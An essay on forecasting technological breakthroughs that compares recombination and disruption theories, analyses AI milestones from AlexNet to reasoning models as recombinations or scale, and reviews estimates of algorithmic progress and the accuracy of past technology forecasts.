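Li, Lin and Wu (2024), in *Can Generative AI Generate Breakthrough Ideas?*, argue that breakthroughs come from replacing old ideas rather than combining them. Nobody would combine a candle with a light bulb, because the bulb does the candle's job better. A microwave oven with a built-in television is a new combination, but it won't replace ordinary microwaves or televisions.

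Li and colleagues analysed 34.8 million journal articles from 1900 to 2010 with a measure called the disruption index. A paper scores high if later papers cite it without citing the work it built on, which suggests that it has replaced that work. Papers that drew on more distant fields scored lower, in every discipline and period. Li and colleagues also compared early and later versions of 3,382 papers, and found that papers became less disruptive when they were broadened. In 48% of cases, a disruptive paper and its most influential reference were in the same field, 24 times as often as chance would predict.

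The measure may exaggerate the effect. A paper with many references is more likely to cite two distant fields, and later papers are more likely to share at least one of its references, which lowers its disruption score. Long reference lists could therefore produce some of the pattern even if drawing on distant fields did not make papers less disruptive.

The two theories are also compatible, because a combination can replace an older technology. Edison's bulb joined a filament with parts that already existed, yet it displaced older lighting. Recombination concerns where an invention's parts come from, while the disruption index measures what happens to earlier work after the invention appears. *The field factor* makes the similar point that no single measure fully captures novelty.

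Inventions that had to wait for a discovery are harder for the theory to explain. Physicists had uranium and sources of neutrons in 1937, but nobody knew until the end of 1938 that neutrons could split uranium nuclei. The first atomic bomb exploded less than seven years later. High-temperature superconductors likewise began with an unexpected measurement on a ceramic. Arthur allows for such cases, since he describes technologies as using natural phenomena that people first have to discover. But if a newly discovered phenomenon counts as just another part, the theory can explain any invention after the fact. In 1937, a complete list of known materials and devices would have given a forecaster little reason to expect the bomb.

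### Why known parts don't give a date

Even when every part is known, the forecaster has to estimate how long the search for a useful combination will take. Suppose exactly one of the 4,950 pairs from 100 components is useful, and researchers test them in random order. At 50 tests a year, the search could end at any time in the next 99 years, and an 80% interval would run from year 10 to year 89. If the useful combination has three components instead of two, the search could take up to 3,234 years.

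If the number of tests instead doubles every year from the same starting point, researchers get through all the pairs in 6.7 years and all the triples in 11.7. Fast growth in research effort therefore makes the search time much less sensitive to the number of combinations. A forecaster may learn more from how fast the number of experiments is growing than from a list of promising ingredients, but only if a useful combination exists and the researchers would recognise it.

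Technologies further in the future are even harder to predict. Fink and Teimouri point out that next year's technologies will be parts of the following year's. A forecaster must therefore predict next year's technologies correctly before predicting the following year's, and errors accumulate with every step.

### Growth shapes under different kinds of search

Recombination can produce almost any of the standard growth curves, depending on how the search for new combinations works. *On Singularities and Black Holes in Combination-Driven Models of Technological Innovation Networks* (Solé, Amor and Valverde, 2016) first assumes that any two inventions can combine. The rate of invention is then proportional to the number of pairs, which grows roughly as $N^2$ for $N$ inventions, so growth is hyperbolic. If each new invention instead modifies a single earlier one, growth is exponential.

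They then let inventions become obsolete. If an invention's usefulness falls as the power $-\gamma$ of the number of inventions made since, and each new invention combines $k$ old ones, then

$$\frac{dN}{dt} \propto N^{k(1-\gamma)}$$

This is the earlier equation $dy/dt = ry^p$ with $p = k(1-\gamma)$. For pairs ($k = 2$), growth is explosive if $\gamma$ is below 0.5, exponential at 0.5 and slower than exponential above 0.5. If inventions become obsolete faster than any such power, growth eventually becomes linear. For example, if only the latest thousand inventions are still usable, there are about 500,000 pairs to try, however many inventions came before.

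Fast obsolescence probably doesn't explain why invention hasn't exploded. Jones reports that more than 80% of all technologies ever developed still appear in new patents, and Youn and colleagues found that older patent codes are used about as often as newer ones. Weitzman's limit on testing fits this evidence better.

Some models allow combinations of any size, which makes growth even more explosive. *The TAP equation* (2022) describes a model based on the "adjacent possible", meaning everything people could make next from what they already have. In a continuous version in *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* (2024), each extra component at the start halves the time until the number of inventions becomes infinite. The predicted date therefore depends almost entirely on how one counts the starting components, and there is no agreed way to count them.

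Counting inventions also ignores how good they are. The light bulb was valuable mainly because it gave better light than a candle, not because it gave people a second source of light. Jones therefore models the quality of the best combination found so far, and treats each combination's quality as a random draw. The shape of progress depends on how common exceptionally good combinations are. With a thin-tailed distribution, such as the bell curve, they are extremely rare. If the best combination so far is one standard deviation above average, about one in six new ones will beat it. If it is five standard deviations above, fewer than one in 3 million will.

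| How the search works | What grows | Shape |
|---|---|---|
| Each invention modifies one earlier invention | Number of inventions | Exponential |
| Inventors try all pairs, and old inventions stay useful | Number of inventions | Hyperbolic |
| Only recent inventions can combine | Number of inventions | Eventually linear |
| The number of tests is fixed | Number of inventions | Linear |
| The number of tests grows with the economy | Number of inventions | Exponential |
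| Thin tail, and the number of tests grows exponentially | Quality of the best | Linear or slower |
| Thin tail, and researchers assess every combination of an exponentially growing set of parts | Quality of the best | Usually exponential |
| Thick tail, and the number of tests grows exponentially | Quality of the best | Exponential, with large jumps |

Jones favours the second-to-last row, in which the explosion of possibilities offsets the growing difficulty of finding something better. For this to happen, researchers must assess a huge number of combinations. Jones replies that they can dismiss most bad ones immediately, much as chess grandmasters ignore most possible moves. But just 266 ideas have about $10^{80}$ possible combinations, roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe. *Taking a stab at some psychohistory* reports that Agrawal and colleagues expect the number of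 combinations eventually to outgrow any AI's ability to search them, after which progress slows.

### Smooth progress or bursts

Jones also shows that after $K$ independent attempts, the chance that the next one beats the best so far is about $1/K$, whatever the distribution of quality. If the total number of attempts ever made doubles every year, each year therefore has a 50% chance of bringing a new record. Even with this steady growth in effort, there is a one-in-eight chance of three years without a breakthrough.

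The size of each improvement depends on the distribution. With an exponential tail, which is thin, new records beat old ones by the same average amount, so improvements get smaller in percentage terms. A Pareto distribution with exponent 1 has a thick tail, and half of its new records are at least twice as good as the old one, while a tenth are at least ten times as good. Progress with a thick tail therefore comes in bursts, even when the search process stays the same.

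Jones sees support for thin tails in patent data. The number of "breakthrough" patents, those that differ from earlier patents and resemble later ones, rose more than 20-fold over the twentieth century without a matching rise in economic growth. If each new idea were a large proportional improvement, a constant flow of ideas would be enough for steady growth, so the data suggest that most ideas are small improvements. But this evidence concerns the whole economy, where thousands of separate improvements average out. Progress in one field can be much less smooth, especially if it depends on a few methods.

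Bursts can also come from a new component or a cheaper test. Adding one component to 100 others creates 100 new pairs and 4,950 new triples. If researchers had already tried all the old combinations, progress would speed up until they had worked through the new ones. If they already had far more combinations than they could test, the new component would make little difference unless it was unusually good. A cheaper or faster test would help more because it would let them work through the backlog, as may have happened when OpenAI tried about 4,000 open mathematical problems at once. To judge whether a new component or cheaper testing is more likely to cause a burst, a forecaster should therefore ask whether the field is short of ideas or short of tests.

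## Whether AI breakthroughs recombined known methods

AI is a good field for testing the theory of recombination, because its main breakthroughs are recent and the papers that introduced them cite the earlier work they used. A forecaster can look up when each part appeared and ask why nobody had combined them sooner.

### A sorting rule

A breakthrough counts as *scale* if developers ran a known method with more computing power, data or parameters. It counts as *recombination* if they joined components that had all appeared before, but never together. It counts as a *new component* if the gain depends on a part that no earlier work contained.

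Used carelessly, this rule makes everything a recombination, since every program consists of old instructions in a new order. Four steps help to prevent that:

1. Name the components at the level of detail at which researchers of the time would cite a paper for them. A particular search algorithm qualifies, but "mathematics" doesn't.
2. Date each component by its first published use, in any field.
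3. Check what happens without each component. If removing a new part destroys most of the gain, the breakthrough is a new component, however many old parts surround it.
4. State what had been missing. If somebody had already joined the parts and lacked only chips or data, the breakthrough is scale.

Step 3 needs experiments that developers often don't publish, so some cases remain doubtful.

### AlexNet

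In the 2012 ImageNet contest, programs had to name the objects in photographs, with five guesses for each. AlexNet got all five wrong on 15.3% of the images, and the runner-up did so on 26.2%. The paper about it, *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, cites sources for the main parts:

| Component | Date |
|---|---|
| Backpropagation, which works out how to adjust each connection in a network | 1970s |
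| Convolutional networks, which look for the same patterns everywhere in an image | 1980 |
| ImageNet, a very large collection of labelled photographs | 2009 |
| Rectified linear units, artificial neurons that train several times faster than older ones | 2009–2010 |
| Convolutional networks on graphics chips (GPUs) | By 2011 |
| Dropout, which switches off random neurons during training so that the network can't simply memorise | July 2012 |

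Dating a method correctly requires looking beyond its most famous paper. Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise* notes that Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues popularised backpropagation but didn't discover it.

AlexNet also had some new design details, but they contributed fairly little. Splitting the network across two GPUs, normalising its signals and changing how it summarised neighbouring signals cut the error by 1.2, 1.2 and 0.3 percentage points respectively. Even if these gains add up fully, they total 2.7 points, whereas AlexNet beat the best published result on the 2010 version of the contest by 8.7 points.

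Data and computing power mattered more. AlexNet had 60 million parameters and was trained on 1.2 million images in under a week on two GPUs. Its creators later called ImageNet the "essential missing ingredient". AlexNet was therefore a recombination of known methods, except perhaps for dropout, which the same laboratory had introduced only months earlier. The network overfitted badly without dropout, but the paper doesn't report what the error would have been.

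Few people expected the result. Most vision researchers believed that a good system needed careful design by hand, and a leading conference had rejected a paper by Yann LeCun and collaborators because it used neural networks. AlexNet's creators correctly predicted that faster GPUs and bigger datasets would bring better results. By 2015 the error had fallen by another factor of three, although technical advances also helped.

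### AlphaGo

In October 2015 Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the European Go champion 5–0. Many had thought a win against a professional was at least ten years away. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang et al., 2016) cites earlier work for all the main parts of AlphaGo. Monte Carlo tree search, which explores promising moves by playing out simulated games, dates from 2006. Policy gradients, which make a program more likely to repeat choices that led to a win, date from 1992. Researchers first used convolutional networks to predict expert Go moves in 2008, and two groups had published much deeper versions by 2015.

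AlphaGo uses one network to suggest moves and another, the value network, to estimate who is winning. Its tree search concentrates on the suggested moves and scores each new position by averaging the value network's estimate with the result of a quick simulated game. Earlier programs had also guided tree search with learned predictions, but they used much simpler models.

DeepMind tested whether combining AlphaGo's two ways of judging a position mattered by playing different versions against each other. The version with both won at least 95% of its games against versions with only one. Hardware mattered less. AlphaGo won 494 of 495 games against other Go programs while running on a single machine with 8 GPUs, and a version with 176 GPUs beat the single-machine version in 77% of their games.

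Combining AlphaGo's components also required a new trick. The value network at first memorised whole games, and its error was 0.19 on the games it had trained on but 0.37 on others. DeepMind retrained it on 30 million positions, each from a different game that the program had played against itself, and the two errors became almost equal, at about 0.23. AlphaGo still counts as a recombination, but a list of its published components would not have included this fix.

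A forecaster who followed the work on move prediction would have had some warning of AlphaGo's strength. An earlier convolutional network, playing without any search, had won 11% of its games against Pachi, a strong Go program. AlphaGo's move network won 85% of its games against Pachi, also without search.

### The transformer and GPT

Google researchers introduced the transformer in 2017. Its central part is attention, which lets a network weigh how relevant each word is to the others. Translation systems had used attention since 2014, and by 2016 researchers had applied it within a single text. The transformer also used two existing aids to training deep networks, residual connections (2015) and layer normalisation (2016).

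The transformer's decisive step was to remove recurrence, which had made earlier language models read one word after another. Without it, GPUs could process a whole passage at once during training. The transformer also ran several attention calculations side by side, which was new. It was mainly a recombination, but of the five cases it comes closest to being a new component. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) cites a comparison in which a transformer matched a 2014 translation system with 61 times less compute.

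OpenAI's first GPT model, from 2018, trained a transformer to predict the next word. In Freethink's *There are no new ideas in AI — only new datasets*, the AI researcher Jack Morris traces this kind of training to Claude Shannon's work in the 1940s. GPT-3, from 2020, used nearly the same design as GPT-2 but was more than 100 times larger, so it counts as an advance in scale.

Forecasters could have anticipated some of GPT-3's success. Researchers showed in 2017 that the loss of older language models fell smoothly as data and model size grew. Yet the pseudonymous writer Gwern recalls in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* that most readers found the GPT-3 paper disappointing. Half a year later, the paper had won a best-paper award and researchers were calling the result obvious.

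### ChatGPT

ChatGPT, released in November 2022, combined a GPT model with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and the language model is then trained to produce answers that the second model rates highly. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind used RLHF to train simulated robots in 2017, and OpenAI had applied it to language by 2019. Morris dates the method later, to InstructGPT, which OpenAI published in early 2022.

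The missing piece was a language model good enough to be worth steering. Steering GPT-3 took little data and computing power compared with training it, yet the gain was large. OpenAI found that people preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3, which has 175 billion.

ChatGPT was a modest step beyond InstructGPT, with some improvements and a convenient website. In May 2022, Gwern had predicted that large companies would be too afraid of bad publicity to give the public direct access to their models. Gwern later called this the most important mistake in the forecast, and thinks nobody inside or outside OpenAI foresaw how popular ChatGPT would be. A capability curve would not have helped predict that popularity, because it only measures what AI can do.

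### Reasoning models

OpenAI released o1 in September 2024, and DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 and published its method. The model writes out its reasoning before it answers, a program checks the answer, and reinforcement learning makes successful reasoning more likely. Policy gradients, a type of reinforcement learning, were more than 30 years old by then, and researchers had been prompting language models to write out intermediate steps since at least 2022.

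Beren Millidge's *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) explains why the combination had not worked earlier. Reinforcement learning can only reinforce successes, so the language model has to succeed sometimes before training starts. Suppose a model tries each problem 16 times. If it succeeds on 0.1% of attempts, fewer than 2% of the problems produce any success to learn from. If it succeeds on 10%, about 81% do. A gradual improvement in the underlying model can therefore make a previously useless method work quite suddenly.

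DeepSeek reported that reinforcement learning alone raised a model's score on a 2024 mathematics contest from 15.6% to 71.0%. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the change to reasoning models improved performance as much as a tenfold increase in pre-training compute would have, although the models cost more to run.

Later progress came largely from scale. According to SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science*, OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o. For 18 months, OpenAI's gains came from further training and more reinforcement learning.

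Gwern had come close to predicting this breakthrough. In the May 2022 forecast, 28 months before o1, Gwern suggested that language models, written-out reasoning, tree search and growing computing power might together bring automated theorem proving near a "phase transition". But Gwern offered this as a "perhaps" at the end of a long list, and some of the other items never happened. The combination also included tree search, which DeepSeek tried for R1 and gave up.

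### How long the parts waited

The next table puts the cases side by side. It leaves out the base models themselves, which kept improving.

| Breakthrough | Oldest part | Newest part | What had been missing | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, 2012 | 1970s | 2012 | Labelled images and computing power | Recombination |
| AlphaGo, 2015 | 1980 | 2015 | A good way to judge positions | Recombination |
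| Transformer, 2017 | 2014 | 2016 | A design that made full use of GPUs | Recombination, with a new part |
| GPT-3, 2020 | 2017 | 2019 | Computing power and money | Scale |
| ChatGPT, 2022 | 2017 | 2022 | A strong base model and an easy way to use it | Recombination |
| o1, 2024 | 1992 | 2022 | A base model that could earn rewards | Recombination |

Some of these combinations appeared more than 30 years after their oldest part, but all appeared within about three years of their newest. The time since the newest part is more useful to a forecaster, because nobody could have built the system before that part existed. These short gaps suggest that AI researchers try new parts quickly, and that strong enough models, data or chips were usually scarcer than the idea of combining the parts.

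However, the table includes only famous successes. Like the studies of published papers and patents, it can't show how likely an untried combination is to work.

The mathematics systems of 2026 can't yet be sorted in this way, because OpenAI and Anthropic have published much more about the proofs than about how they built the models that found them. OpenAI made thousands of attempts, and a typical result took a few hours of computing. This suggests that scale played a part, but outsiders can't rule out a new training method. Secret methods can matter a great deal. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) estimates that developer-specific technology causes up to 61-fold differences in the compute needed to reach the same ability.

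### New ideas or new data?

Morris thinks the big AI breakthroughs used old ideas, and that each let developers train models on a new source of data. AlexNet opened up ImageNet, transformers the text of the web, RLHF human judgments, and reasoning models "verifiers" such as calculators and compilers. Morris expects the next breakthrough to come from another new source, perhaps video or robots. Morris also suggests that another design might have learned the same things from the same text if nobody had invented the transformer. After about a year of adjustments, researchers got a rival design to perform about as well as a transformer on the same data.

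AlexNet fits this account very well, and its creators largely agree with it. The later cases fit less well. The web was full of text before 2017, and compilers had existed for decades before o1, but developers could not make good use of either until they had the right design or a strong enough base model. In these cases the breakthrough made the data source useful, so a forecaster who looked only for untapped data would not have known when to expect the breakthrough. AlphaGo, which isn't on Morris's list, produced much of its own data by playing against itself.

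Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, by Dwarkesh Patel and J. Han, partly tests the claim. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a published recipe for building a model and a published collection of training text, then trained small models on different combinations of recipe and text. At the largest scale they tested, better data had made training 12 times more efficient, and better recipes had made it 3.7 times more efficient.

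This supports Morris's view that data is important, but it provides little evidence about new sources of data. Most of the collections were selected from the same copy of the web, so the gain came from choosing better pages. The models were also tiny by current standards, and their tests were easy. Patel and Han warn that careful selection may matter less for large models. They also think new recipes were valuable mainly because they let developers train much larger models without failures, but their experiment doesn't measure that benefit.

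### How much is still missing?

Some sceptics believe that today's language models can't lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the full range of human abilities, without a new paradigm. In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, published on Astral Codex Ten in May 2026, Scott Alexander replied that needing a new paradigm would not put AGI far off. He argued that AGI would probably still use neural networks and deep learning, so the new paradigm might be about as large an advance as the transformer.

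Alexander then estimates the wait with Lindy's Law, as in the earlier essay on sigmoids. The transformer was nine years old, so the rule gives an even chance of an equally large advance within nine more years and a 25% chance within three. For an advance as large as deep learning, which Alexander dates to 2010, it gives a 25% chance within about five years.

The answer depends on which past advances count as equally large. Alexander's list also includes RLHF in 2022 and reasoning in 2024. If the missing piece is only as large as one of those, the same formula puts the 25% point at about 16 or 8 months, respectively. The list has no entries between 1967 and 2010, then four in 14 years. Breakthroughs may have become more frequent, or recent ones may look larger now than they will in 30 years.

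Alexander also expects developers to pay little attention to new paradigms while scaling still works. If scaling stopped working, he thinks they would try the proposals they already had and continue from there. This is plausible for ideas that need only money and chips, as GPT-3 did, but less plausible if the missing idea doesn't exist yet.

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes distinguishes foundational advances, such as the ideas behind AlphaGo and language models, from the engineering that makes them work efficiently. Byrnes raises the possibility that AI could speed up the engineering a great deal without speeding up the search for foundations, but accepts that the distinction is a matter of degree.

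One of Byrnes's examples is belief propagation, a method for calculating probabilities in a network of connected facts, which Judea Pearl introduced in 1982. Computers of the 1960s could have run it, so more computing power would not have produced it sooner. But the engineer Robert Gallager had already published essentially the same method in 1962, for correcting errors in transmitted messages. The statistician Radford Neal recognised the match only in 1996. Gallager accepted approximate answers but didn't see how widely the method applied. Pearl saw that, but at first insisted on exact answers, which limited the method to simple networks. The most useful version combined Gallager's approximate answers with Pearl's wider range of uses.

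This history supports Byrnes's point that computing power isn't always the obstacle. It also weakens the conclusion that AI couldn't help, since an AI system that had read both literatures might have made the connection decades earlier. AlphaGo is also a weak example for Byrnes, because most of its foundations had already been published. The concern is strongest for breakthroughs that need a new component, and none of the five cases clearly did.

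### A few large changes or many small ones

Most AI progress could still have come from minor improvements rather than famous breakthroughs. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) takes this view, attributing gains in algorithmic efficiency largely to many incremental changes. Results from a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible support this. Competitors cut the training time 15-fold with 21 separate changes, an average speed-up of about 14% each.

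Ho and colleagues made the best-known estimate of the overall pace. They collected results for 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and fitted a scaling law in which a model's size and data count for more each year:

$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}\,e^{-a(Y-Y_0)} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}\,e^{-b(Y-Y_0)}$$

Here $L$ is the loss, $N$ the number of parameters, $D$ the amount of training data and $Y$ the year. The constants $a$ and $b$ measure how fast algorithms improve. The compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months, with a 95% interval from about 5 to 14 months. Extending that trend from 2014 to 2023 gives a 22,000-fold gain in compute efficiency. The transformer's estimated contribution was about 7-fold, or 20% of the total on a logarithmic scale, so small improvements could account for much of the rest.

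But the formula assumes steady improvement, so it can't show whether progress came in steps. Ho and colleagues acknowledge this and note that they didn't directly observe a gain of even 10,000-fold anywhere in their data.

Gundlach and colleagues reached a very different split by measuring how the gain from each change depends on scale. Suppose the reducible part of the loss falls as $C^{-a}$ for an old design and $C^{-b}$ for a new one, where $C$ is compute and $b$ is greater than $a$. To match the new design, the old one needs compute proportional to $C^{b/a}$. The new design's advantage is therefore proportional to

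$$\frac{C^{b/a}}{C} = C^{\,b/a - 1}$$

The transformer's advantage over the older LSTM design keeps growing as developers add compute, even if nobody invents anything else. The revised version of the paper extrapolates this advantage to the training compute of a typical notable model in 2023 and estimates it at 352-fold. The largest training runs that year used far more compute.

| Change | Estimated gain at that scale |
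|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352-fold |
| Better balance between model size and data ("Chinchilla" scaling) | 3.7-fold |
| All the other changes they included | 2.6-fold |
| Total | About 3,360-fold |

The first two changes make up 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale, and would still make up 72% if the whole 22,000-fold gain was real. On this account, much of what looked like a steady flow of inventions was one recombination from 2017 whose benefit increased each year as training runs grew.

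How fast algorithms appear to improve depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever larger transformers with one later improvement, worth a constant factor of two. The transformers' efficiency grows by 63% a year relative to LSTMs, but not at all relative to ordinary transformers.

The 352-fold figure is uncertain because it comes from models with fewer than 30 million parameters. In the Epoch AI review, Anson Ho, who led the 2024 study, objects that an earlier version of the paper extrapolated across five orders of magnitude. Ho also points out that capabilities had recently improved without much growth in training compute, which better data explains more easily. Researchers have put far less effort into tuning LSTMs at large scale than into tuning transformers, which could exaggerate the gap.

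Byrnes's *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) largely accepts the account of Gundlach and colleagues. Byrnes guesses that, apart from the transformer, improvements to the core learning algorithm since 2018 have brought a gain of less than 10-fold, or about 30% a year. Tuning a program to its hardware can also save a lot, but these savings run out because a program can't use more than 100% of a chip. In the speed contest, one 9% gain came from just installing a newer version of a standard software library.

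Both sets of experiments also suggest that improvements overlap. Gundlach and colleagues measured several changes one at a time, and the separate gains multiplied to 21.7-fold, but the changes together gave only 7.9-fold. Patel and Han's separate gains from data and recipes multiply to 44-fold, but their combined gain of 57% a year comes to only 15-fold over six years. In both cases, the combined gain was about a third of the product of the separate gains. Forecasts that combine the published gains of many small methods can therefore overstate progress, although AlphaGo shows that some parts work much better together.

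These studies measure the efficiency of pre-training, so they don't settle how much RLHF and reasoning contributed. Byrnes argues that efficiency is the wrong measure for changes that let models do new things. The evidence suggests that a few large changes in pre-training mattered most up to 2023, followed by better data. Comparable measurements don't exist for the years since.

### Using components in a forecast

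A forecaster can start by listing combinations of known methods that nobody has made work and noting what each one lacks. The list should include ideas that researchers tried and dropped. Gwern reread old papers and found many that "were onto the right things", such as training one model on several kinds of data, but lacked the data and computing power to succeed. Reinforcement learning on language models belonged on this list until base models improved.

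The next step is to estimate when the missing piece will arrive, which takes only simple arithmetic if that piece is computing power. Suppose a combination needs 1,000 times more compute than any developer would risk on an unproven idea, and the amount they would risk grows 5-fold a year, as fast as frontier training compute. Developers would then be willing to run the experiment in about 4.3 years. If software also becomes 10 times more efficient each year, the wait falls to about 1.8 years. With Ho's range of 2-fold to 50-fold a year for software, the wait is between 1.3 and 3 years.

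If the missing piece is a capable base model, the forecaster can track how often current models succeed without the new training. A rise from 0.1% to 1% barely changes a benchmark score, but it gives a model ten times as many successes to learn from in training.

Small experiments give only limited guidance. Gundlach and colleagues warn that methods which work well at scale may look unimpressive in small tests, and some might even do worse there. A disappointing early result therefore shouldn't rule out a combination. But searching can also waste computing power. Gwern followed automated searches for better network designs for years and concluded that the computing power would have been better used to make a standard model larger.

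Even with a good list, a forecaster can predict that some breakthrough will come more confidently than which one it will be. Suppose the list has ten combinations, each with an independent 5% chance of succeeding in any year. The chance that at least one succeeds within three years is 79%, but the chance for any particular one is only 14%. These percentages would be guesses, since nobody knows how often such combinations fail. The list will also miss some breakthroughs. Diffusion models, which became the leading method for generating images, surprised the field in 2020, and two years later Gwern had still not seen anyone explain why people should have expected them.

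## The track record of technology forecasts

How far to trust a fitted curve or a list of likely breakthroughs depends partly on how accurate earlier forecasts were. Researchers have checked two kinds of technology forecast against later events. One extends a measured trend, usually in the cost of a product, and the other is a judgment about what people will invent and when. Forecasters can reuse the error sizes measured for trend forecasts, but the hit rates for judgments depend heavily on who graded them.

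### Moore's law and Wright's law

Gordon Moore of Intel predicted that the number of transistors on a chip would double every two years. In the general form of Moore's law, a technology's cost falls by the same percentage every year. In Wright's law, which dates from 1936, the cost falls by the same percentage each time the total number of units ever made doubles:

$$\text{Moore: } p = p_0\,e^{-gt} \qquad\qquad \text{Wright: } p = p_0\,x^{-w}$$

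Here $p$ is the cost, $p_0$ the starting cost, $t$ the time and $x$ the cumulative production as a multiple of its starting level. Forecasters estimate $g$ and $w$ from past data.

If production grows exponentially, both laws give the same forecast. For example, if each doubling of cumulative production cuts the cost by 20%, and production doubles every two years, Wright's law implies a fall of 20% every two years. This is the same as Moore's law with a fall of about 11% a year. The forecasts differ only if production growth speeds up or slows down, and Wright's law then also requires a forecast of production.

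In 2013 Béla Nagy and colleagues tested Moore's law, Wright's law and several alternatives on the cost histories of many technologies. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, say the two laws roughly tied for first place. *Technological Parasitism* (2019) quotes the finding that Wright's law was best, with Moore's "not far behind", and that the square root of the logarithmic error grew in a straight line with the length of the forecast. If that line starts near zero, doubling the forecast length makes the logarithmic error about four times as large.

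*How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) also finds only a slight advantage for Wright's law. In the vast majority of cases, the two laws' forecasts were wrong in the same direction and by a similar amount, so agreement between them is little extra evidence that a forecast is right.

### Testing trends on past costs

Farmer and Lafond collected data on 66 technologies, from milk to DNA sequencing, and kept the 53 whose costs had clearly fallen. For each one, they pretended to be in a past year, estimated the pace of change from the six years of data up to that point, and forecast the cost up to 20 years ahead. This gave them 6,391 forecasts to compare with actual costs.

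Forecasts of up to 11 years showed no significant tendency to be too optimistic or too pessimistic. Beyond that, progress was slightly slower than forecast, though few of the technologies' histories are long enough to test this well. Forecasts based on longer histories were also more accurate, as expected if each technology improved at a roughly constant pace. AI forecasters can't rely on this, because METR's time horizons have grown much faster since 2024 than before, so including older data would lower the forecast.

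The selection of technologies probably makes the method look better than it is. Farmer and Lafond chose the 53 by looking at each technology's whole history, including the years they then forecast. A forecaster partway through that history couldn't have known which technologies would keep improving. They left out 13 technologies, including nuclear electricity, whose cost rose by about 14% a year in their data. The sample is also very different from AI, since 39 of the 53 are chemicals or metals, and most of those got cheaper by 10% a year or less.

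Computer chips are a closer comparison. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024) describes a test in which researchers fitted Moore's law to transistor counts from 1970 to 2014. Their forecast ranges contained every count from 2014 to 2018. The result is good, but four years is a short test after 44 years of data.

### Experts against simple models

*Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (Meng, Way and colleagues, 2021) compared forecasts from experts and from four simple models based on Moore's and Wright's laws with the actual 2019 costs of six energy technologies. The forecasts started from various past years. The models' ranges included the actual costs more often than the experts' ranges did, and the models' central forecasts were closer.

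However, all the methods underestimated progress in almost all the technologies. Meng and colleagues think the likely cause was a change across the whole energy sector, driven by policy and by social and market forces. If so, the errors had a common cause, and a forecaster who averaged many of these forecasts would still have underestimated progress.

Although the experts had a worse record, they generally gave narrower ranges for 2030 than the models did. Expert opinion can also change quickly. According to *Expert elicitation survey predicts 37% to 49% declines in wind energy costs*, experts in 2020 expected wind power in 2050 to cost half as much as experts had predicted five years earlier. Experts sometimes underestimate costs too. Farmer and Lafond cite forecasts of US nuclear power costs that were too low by a factor of about three for several decades.

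### Judging what people will invent

In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 technical innovations they considered very likely by the end of the century. Richard Albright later asked eight experts to rate each on a five-point scale. A forecast counted as accurate if its average rating was at least "Okay", meaning a good prediction that had come true. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, reports that about 45% passed. "Pervasive business use of computers" was among the best-rated forecasts, and human hibernation was among the worst.

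*What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (Albright, 2002) found that about 80% of the forecasts on computers and communication were correct, so the other fields must have averaged less than 45%. The result is mildly encouraging for AI forecasters, but it comes from a single list of forecasts written as computing was taking off.

Kahn and Wiener's main fault was overconfidence. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90–95% of the estimates on their list of 100 innovations. Muehlhauser considers a weaker reading of that sentence but rejects it, because their book also lists 25 "less likely" innovations and gives them chances of up to 83%. The 100 must have seemed more likely than that. If Kahn and Wiener had given each of the 100 a 45% chance, the list would have been well calibrated.

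Earlier forecasters had a similar hit rate. Wise (1976), in *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, found that fewer than half of the predictions Americans made in those years had come true or were on the way to doing so. Expertise in the specific subject made no difference. Predictions about the effects of a technology were significantly less accurate than predictions about the technology itself, which is a reason for caution about using a capability curve to forecast jobs or economic growth.

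### Two large retrospectives

Later studies graded hundreds of forecasts at a time. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) came from a project that analysed 300 forecasts. The paper tested nine possible influences on accuracy, and only the forecasting method and the time horizon had a statistically significant effect. Fye and colleagues found that experts were best at predicting whether something would happen, while quantitative methods were best at predicting when.

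*Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018) covers only forecasts of ten years or more. To count as a hit, the event had to happen within 30% of the forecast's length on either side of the predicted date. An event forecast in 1990 for 2000, for example, had to happen between 1997 and 2003. If a forecast gave a range of dates, the event had to happen within that range. Mullins took 761 usable forecasts from 16 documents and could check 435, of which 152 (35%) were hits. The hit rate for technology was 37%, compared with an estimated 21% for random guesses. The next table shows the five forecasting methods with more than ten forecasts each.

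| Method | Hits | Forecasts checked | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantitative trends | 38 | 80 | 48% |
| Qualitative trends | 15 | 37 | 41% |
| Models | 41 | 109 | 38% |
| Games and scenarios | 40 | 133 | 30% |
| Expert judgment | 10 | 61 | 16% |

Trends beat experts by three to one in these forecasts. However, all but one of the expert forecasts came from a single 1964 RAND report, so the low score may reflect that report rather than experts in general. The documents that used quantitative trends also varied widely in accuracy. A NASA report had a hit rate of 68%, while a United Nations report on agriculture had 2 hits out of 10.

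Mullins also concludes that every method did better than guessing, but the statistics don't support this. The test was designed to detect methods that did worse than guessing. It didn't find any, but that isn't evidence that they all did better, and the expert forecasts scored slightly below the random rate.

The hit rate was almost the same for ten-year forecasts (34%) as for forecasts of more than 20 years (36%). But the window for a hit widens with distance, from six years for a ten-year forecast to 18 years for a 30-year one, so the similar rates don't show that the distant future is as easy to predict.

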